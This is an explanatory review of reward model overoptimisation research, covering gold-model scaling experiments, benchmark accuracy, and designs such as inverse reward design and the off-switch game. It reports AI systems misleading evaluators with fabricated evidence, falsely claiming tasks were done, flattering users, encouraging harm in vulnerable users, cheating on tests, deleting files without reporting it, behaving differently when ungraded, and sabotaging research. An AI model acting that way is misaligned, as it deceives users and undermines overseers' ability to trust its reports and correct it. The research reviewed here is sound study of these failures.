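Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was the reward model from InstructGPT, with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, and by *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but the answers it yields differ from the model's usual ones by a KL divergence of

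log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 1,000 answers, for example, gives a divergence of 5.9.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The table shows the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration.

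| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more credible than one fitted after all the results were known.

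Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

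Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Penalising divergence did not raise the gold score available at any given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

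The same rise and fall appears in a model small enough to calculate exactly. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a policy chooses among a few outputs whose true rewards are all known. One proxy overrates poor outputs that the policy rarely gives at first. As optimisation increases, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. A more restricted search, which can only adjust one parameter within a budget, avoids most of this loss and ends at 0.60. With a second proxy, whose largest overestimate is equally big but falls on an output the policy already gives often, the restricted search ends at 0.04. Keeping a policy close to its starting point therefore protects against errors on rare outputs but not on common ones.

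Researchers also use gold models to compare methods of training reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three kinds of proxy to select from up to 405 answers. The standard Bradley-Terry proxy gave its chosen answers higher scores than the other two proxies gave theirs, but the gold model scored its choices the lowest of the three.

### How the peak grows with the amount of data

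Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They begin with a theorem about a pool of answers whose true utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a share p of the answers relevant. If a policy learns from M comparisons and moves at most a KL divergence of K away from a policy that knows nothing about the utilities, its average gain over that policy is at most

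σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part containing M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even a perfect reading of the data could not gain more than that. Aouad and colleagues describe a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of √2 of the limit when K and M are large.

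The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy is not using all the information in the data. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can gain nothing and may do harm. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows with log M, and the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M.

√log M grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 and multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would multiply √log M by just 1.2.

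To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, adding prompts to increase the number. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they optimised against each proxy by best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

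They repeated this with *exponential tilting*, which weights each answer in proportion to exp(β × proxy score), where β is now the strength of optimisation. Tilting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they made the labels noisy by drawing them from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. That is about twice the 16 percent error rate that would account for the disagreement among InstructGPT's annotators.

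The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold score that the formula a + b√log M explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

These are close fits, and they rule out much faster growth. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a formula with √M in place of √log M reaches only 0.803, and one with M reaches 0.571. But the data barely distinguish √log M from plain log M, which reaches 0.990 in the same test and fits the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but are inconclusive for every run with the smallest proxy and for the noisy tilting run with the 1.7-billion-parameter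 one. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because, over this range, their curves never differ by more than about 4 percent of the total rise when scaled to the same start and end. The difference would matter for a developer with far more data, because another 500-fold increase would multiply log M by 1.5 but √log M by only 1.2.

The fitted formula also includes a constant, a, which the theorem lacks, so 500 times the data does not necessarily yield 1.4 times the reward. Only the term b√log M grows by that factor. If a is negative, the total gain grows by a larger factor.

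The theorem explains the result less well than the fits suggest. It assumes that utilities are normally distributed, but the gold scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed towards bad answers. More importantly, it assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. Taken literally, this means there should be no gain on the test prompts, because none of their answers appeared in the training data. The proxies did well on them because they had learned features that good answers share. In the theorem, p has to represent all of this generalisation, and nobody has measured it. The formula may therefore be right for reasons other than those in the proof.

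A developer applying the result would face two further problems. First, the experiment measured how high the gold score climbed, while the rule for where to stop comes from the theorem. Second, Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer does not have. They also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, which kept the KL divergence below about 9. They propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

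### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to people's comparisons. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It relies on a fact about the usual RLHF objective, the expected reward minus τ × KL. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises this objective satisfies

r(y) = τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

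The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores and adjust the policy until it fits the comparisons. The policy still contains a learned approximation of U, implicit in how much more or less likely it has become to give each answer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the data set. As the models moved further from the reference policy, this win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, it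 often peaked after a quarter of the data, so most of the training made the summaries worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Adjusting the training to discourage long summaries did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation.

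Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the comparisons, which leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose Alice chose vegetables over ice cream once and ice cream over vegetables once, and the reference policy serves them equally often. DPO then requires only that the trained policy also serve them equally often. The policy would fit the data perfectly if it served each on half of all nights, or if it served each on 1 percent of nights and burnt toast on the other 98 percent. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

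This experiment is weaker evidence about U than one with a gold model, because GPT-4 judged the summaries but did not label the training data. Part of the fall in win rate could come from differences between GPT-4's judgments and those of the original annotators, but such differences would not easily explain why the win rate rose first.

### Benchmark accuracy and the policy that results

Outside these experiments, developers cannot see when the gold score falls. They usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons with known answers. With a gold model, researchers can check whether that accuracy predicts anything about the policy trained with the reward model.

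In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing different shares of the labels. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold model directly. The proxy's accuracy correlated with the result of this comparison at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. They call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh, but proxies of similar accuracy did lead to quite different policies.

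The choice of answers in the benchmark also mattered. The most useful test for reinforcement learning was whether the proxy could tell the best answers from middling ones, while for best-of-n it was whether the proxy could tell middling answers from poor ones. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the policy further, to answers near the top of the gold ranking, so errors there do more harm.

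*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead measured success by performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, many of which have checkable answers. Each of 113 reward models selected from 16 answers per question. The models' scores on the paper's benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

The link between accuracy and results was less clear when Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to roughly 60, so beyond a decent level extra accuracy made no difference. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary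 for good results but not sufficient.

One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but it gives training almost nothing to work with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if the scores of a policy's typical answers have a low variance v, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

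v^(−1/3)

Making the variance 1,000 times smaller thus multiplies the minimum time by ten. So over a training run of ordinary length, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one that gives the answers more widely spread scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy sometimes produced a better policy than the gold reward itself. The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues offer a second explanation for part of what Malik and colleagues saw, and their result agrees with Shang and colleagues' finding that some errors in Û speed up training.

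Newer benchmarks try to measure more than which answer a reward model chooses. Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of such a model's choices predicted little about the performance of the policy trained with it. A score that also required sound reasons, computed on one data set of comparisons, had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' performance. A reward model that chooses the right answer for a wrong reason, such as its length, presumably stops choosing correctly once training has made every answer long.

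Prediction seems harder when the aim is to satisfy individuals with different tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rankings of reward models on two existing personalised benchmarks had almost no relation to the rankings of the results they produced, with correlations of at most 0.14. A new benchmark built for this purpose reached only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, so it is still a weak guide for choosing a reward model for a particular person.

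### What a gold model leaves out

Regret can be measured against the gold model because the model simplifies what people want. It is a neural network fitted to human judgements, so it has errors too. If a policy learns to exploit an error that the proxy and the gold model share, both scores rise and the result looks like an improvement.

Gao and colleagues regard it as the main limitation of their results that they measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people intend. They cite a simulated robot hand, trained on people's judgements of video, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model fitted to those judgements would have scored this as a success.

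A gold model also gives each answer to a prompt a single number, so it ranks the answers consistently. It could not represent the student whose choices and prices were inconsistent, or someone who has not decided how to weigh health against pleasure. Adding random noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, does not imitate mistakes that most people share, such as the one in the Linda problem.

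Even the size of the decline depends on which gold model the researchers pick. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the gold score hardly fell under any proxy. When they switched to a gold model whose training data had 15 percent of the labels reversed, the score fell under nearly all of them. The two gold models had the same architecture and training prompts. A real person differs from either of them far more than they differ from each other, so the point where a gold score peaks is a poor guide to when developers should stop optimising for people.

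The direction of the bias is hard to know. Proxies in these experiments are small, which probably makes them easier to exploit than the reward models that leading developers use. But a neural network may be able to imitate another network more easily than it could imitate a person. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking partly to the compression of many human aims, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score. In a gold-model experiment, the gold model has already compressed those aims before it produces any labels. A proxy that matched the gold model exactly would have no regret by the experiment's measure, even if the gold model gave the same score to an honest answer and a convincing false one.

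## Observations of trained and deployed systems

There is no gold score for real users, so anyone who suspects that a trained system serves people badly needs other evidence of what those people wanted, such as a question with a known answer, a rule the user set, or what people say when asked. This evidence is less exact than a gold score, but it can come from real systems and real people.

### Three explanations for the same failure

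A model that serves people badly after training may have gone wrong in three ways:

- *Wrong reward*: Û scores the bad behaviour above the good behaviour, and training raised the score as intended.
- *Poor optimisation*: Û scores the good behaviour higher, but training failed to find it.
- *Different goal*: Û scores the good behaviour higher and the model did well in training, but it learned to pursue something else that happened to earn reward there.

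*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent learned a different goal from the intended one. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. If the coin was on the left, it would run the wrong way, even though the reward function was correct.

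Someone who can compute the reward can tell these explanations apart by scoring the model's behaviour twice.

| | Score in training | Score of the behaviour that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | High |
| Poor optimisation | Low | Low |
| Different goal | High | Low |

Outsiders usually see only a system's behaviour, because companies rarely publish their reward functions. Even a developer may be unable to tell whether a fault comes from the reward model or from how the language model generalised, since both can contribute. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery in casual conversation, the language model may learn to please people in general. It may then flatter them on serious questions too, where the reward model would have scored honesty higher.

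### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

The clearest evidence comes from tasks whose answers researchers can check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes to judge a program. These evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

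For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the data set. True correctness meant choosing the right answer to a question or passing all of a program's tests, which averaged 34.

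| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, so they were not getting lazier. The trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 percent, but its error was easy to spot.

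To find the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and evaluators approved wrong outputs much less often than after ordinary RLHF. The training method was the same, so the main cause was the wrong reward rather than poor optimisation.

The proxy was wrong mostly because the evaluators were wrong. Scores from the two simple tests correlated at 0.59 with a person's verdict on a program, while two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63. The proxy therefore predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as a second evaluator could, so a more accurate copy of human judgement would have helped little. In the terms used for Alice's dinners, the gap between U and the behaviour was larger than the gap between the behaviour and Û.

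The experiment does not show what the models had learned to pursue. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing. These models may have learned which outputs win approval without representing them as deceptive, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing.

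### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

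OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

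A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favors, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. If it has three tenths, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points.

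The evidence of what people wanted was mixed. In a trial before the release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. Afterwards, it judged the update partly by its own Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI published no figure for how much worse the update served people.

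The most likely explanation is a wrong reward. The trial users approved of the model, which is evidence against poor optimisation, at least of the thumbs signal. But OpenAI does not report retraining the model without that signal, as Wen and colleagues did when they replaced their reward, so its account of the cause is an informed guess. It also does not report how the combined reward scored the worst answers. If the reward favoured flattery only in harmless conversations and the model carried the habit into serious ones, part of the problem was that the model had learned a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

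*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This describes a gap between a user's immediate and later judgements. Someone who enjoys being told that her plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later, but the reward records only her first reaction.

### Ratings from users who can be manipulated

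Users differ in how easily they reward bad answers, and a model may learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations with these users, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made well-rated responses more likely.

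In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim it had booked the ticket, or to talk users out of travelling. In another setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, because they gave it good ratings for doing so.

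The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the second setting gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful plans among those 2 percent and behaved properly with everyone else.

A model has only a small incentive to single out vulnerable users. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and that 98% of users always rate sound advice up and encouragement down, while the vulnerable 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everyone produces −0.96. Giving each group the response it prefers produces 1, which someone monitoring the average would see as a slight improvement of 0.04 over sound advice for everyone.

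Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change in the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users, presumably because few of the test questions resembled those users' messages. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

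Because Williams and colleagues designed the ratings, they know the reward was wrong. In some runs, poor optimisation limited the harm to simulated users. When the researchers tried to optimise ratings over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the models did not become much more harmful than with one or two steps. A better training method could therefore make a system with a wrong reward more harmful.

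In their written reasoning, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when they had to misread the situation to do so. Taken at face value, this would mean that the models wanted to help and were mistaken about how. But a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers think training had taught the models to rationalise whatever earned reward.

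The experiment shows that harm can result even if only a small minority of users reward such behaviour, and an average over all users would hide that harm. No real users took part, so the experiment does not show how many people would reward the behaviour.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed can learn from what people click on, reply to and share, without using ratings. Suppose Alice sees a post claiming that vegetables are bad for you. She writes three angry replies and goes to bed annoyed. A system that optimises engagement counts the post as a success and selects more posts like it.

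*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. The ranking amplified divisive content, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

A wrong reward is the natural explanation here too, because engagement is a poor measure of what Alice wants. A feed that sorts posts by predicted engagement is unlikely to have a different goal, since its choices follow directly from the scores. It may optimise poorly if its predictions are inaccurate, but better predictions would bring Alice more posts that make her angry.

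This conclusion treats users' statements as the better guide to U, an assumption that needs an argument. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences depending on whether they chose between bets or priced them, so a different survey question might produce a different ranking of posts. People may also describe the reader they would like to be. Alice might tell a researcher that she wants more local news and then never read it, either because she lacks self-control or because she doesn't want it very much. After years of using a feed, people may also have come to like what it shows them.

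A thumbs-up is also a stated preference. In the GPT-4o episode, users' immediate ratings favoured the sycophantic model, and the objections to it were based on later judgement and a written standard. On Twitter, what users said counted against the feed. Stated preferences are therefore not reliably better than behaviour, and a conflict between the two shows only that at least one of them misrepresents U. Statements seem most trustworthy when people know the consequences and have had time to think, and neither a quick rating nor a survey about a single post meets those conditions.

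### Cheating by current agents

Many AI systems now work as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Wang and colleagues explain that developers train models partly with automatic checks, such as tests for computer code, which reward a result regardless of how the model obtained it. The proxy here is a rule somebody wrote rather than a function learned from people, but it can diverge from what people want in the same way.

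In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full range of scores for 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
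| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The figures are imprecise (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The figures also count every cheat equally, so they measure how often agents broke the rules rather than how much anyone lost.

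The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automatic monitor to look for banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. It didn't prompt any model to cheat, but every model it checked tried to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

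That finding fits all three explanations. If a model often cheats, its developers may have accidentally rewarded cheating, or penalised it too rarely for training to remove it. The model may also have learned a goal, such as passing tests, that earned reward when honest work was the only way to pass.

Misunderstanding what the user wanted may explain some cheating, but some models cheated even when told which actions were forbidden. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs, mostly by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system. The rate fell to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating.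 Four models cheated more under a warning than without one.

The instructions were explicit, so misunderstanding cannot explain the cheating that remained. The other three quarters of the cheating may have stopped because the instructions cleared up a misunderstanding or because they threatened failure. A model that cares about the user's wishes and one that cares only about passing would both have a reason to stop. An instruction without the threat would distinguish them better, though a model might still infer the threat.

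Agents also cheat more when they see others do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected.

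This last result is hard to explain if acceptance was the agents' only goal. Some may have expected a second attempt to succeed, but others were probably imitating what they saw. The same model can thus cheat rarely or almost always depending on its surroundings, so no single cheating rate describes well what it pursues.

Reports from everyday use are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 9.1 percent of them as sycophancy and 6.0 percent as reward hacking, but nobody verified the events. The figures also don't measure how often agents misbehave, because users who are satisfied or don't notice a failure don't file reports. For example, a user may believe an agent's false claim that her ticket is booked.

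### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A model might learn to pursue the approval of whatever grades it, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. This differs from reward hacking because a model can cheat from habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without considering how its work will be scored. A reward-seeker does consider the scoring, but it may behave well as long as it expects honest work to score best.

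Reward-seeking can do harm even if the reward is exactly right, because the model may behave differently once it believes that nobody is grading it. Until then, the problem does not show in the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

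To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

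If the first copy uses the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. As a check, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

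The method also worked on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief made only a small difference to the early version's behavior. A good score on an honesty test could therefore come from a model that values honesty or from one that has correctly guessed what the test rewards.

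Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, contain related findings. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior. These findings are weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the grader gap, because a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

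*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blames its own security failures and two model faults described in earlier system cards, which are motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either fault could arise because the reward counted only the finished task, or because the model had learned to value finishing above everything else.

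An earlier Anthropic experiment shows that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on them. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals and to sabotage research. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both models earned reward by cheating, so inspecting the reward function would not have revealed which was more dangerous.

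## Tests of designs that treat the approximation as uncertain

A system that simply maximises Û behaves as if its estimate could not be wrong. Other designs track how wrong the estimate might be, limit how hard the system optimises it, or keep correcting it. Most tests of these designs used small simulated worlds where the researchers had written U themselves.

### Reading a stated reward as evidence

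An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that achieves this wherever she tests it. She never mentions lava, because there is none nearby, so a robot that takes the function literally may later drive straight through some. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat the function she wrote as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that

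P(written function, given the intended one) is proportional to exp(β × G)

where G is the true reward that the written function would earn in the environment she had in mind. Without lava in that environment, every possible value for lava leads to the same behaviour. Her function is therefore evidence about grass and dirt but not about lava.

Suppose that each step costs 1 point and the robot considers three values for crossing lava equally likely: −10, 0 and +10.

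| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, 4 steps | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around, 10 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the reward functions it considers possible still drives across the lava, as does a robot that takes its given reward function literally. Uncertainty protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the highest worst-case reward.

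Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this combination on grid maps. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the harder version, the robot had 50 numerical readings for each square but no lava detector. It still avoided lava much better than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

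This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises too, so it would go around the unfamiliar squares even if they held gold. The method assumes that the designer's errors are unsystematic and that the candidates include something close to the true function. An engineer who misjudged the value of grass in her own tests would pass that mistake on to the robot.

### The off-switch game

An uncertain system may also have a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

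Suppose Alice's assistant has found her a holiday that is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Booking it at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant asks Alice and she never makes a mistake, the good holidays go ahead and the bad ones do not, which is worth 0.6. If she decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

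0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

This is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. The same calculation for more confident assistants gives:

| Confidence that the holiday is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asks if Alice's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 − e | 40% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 − e | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 1% |

The assistant asks only if it thinks Alice is less likely to be wrong than it is.

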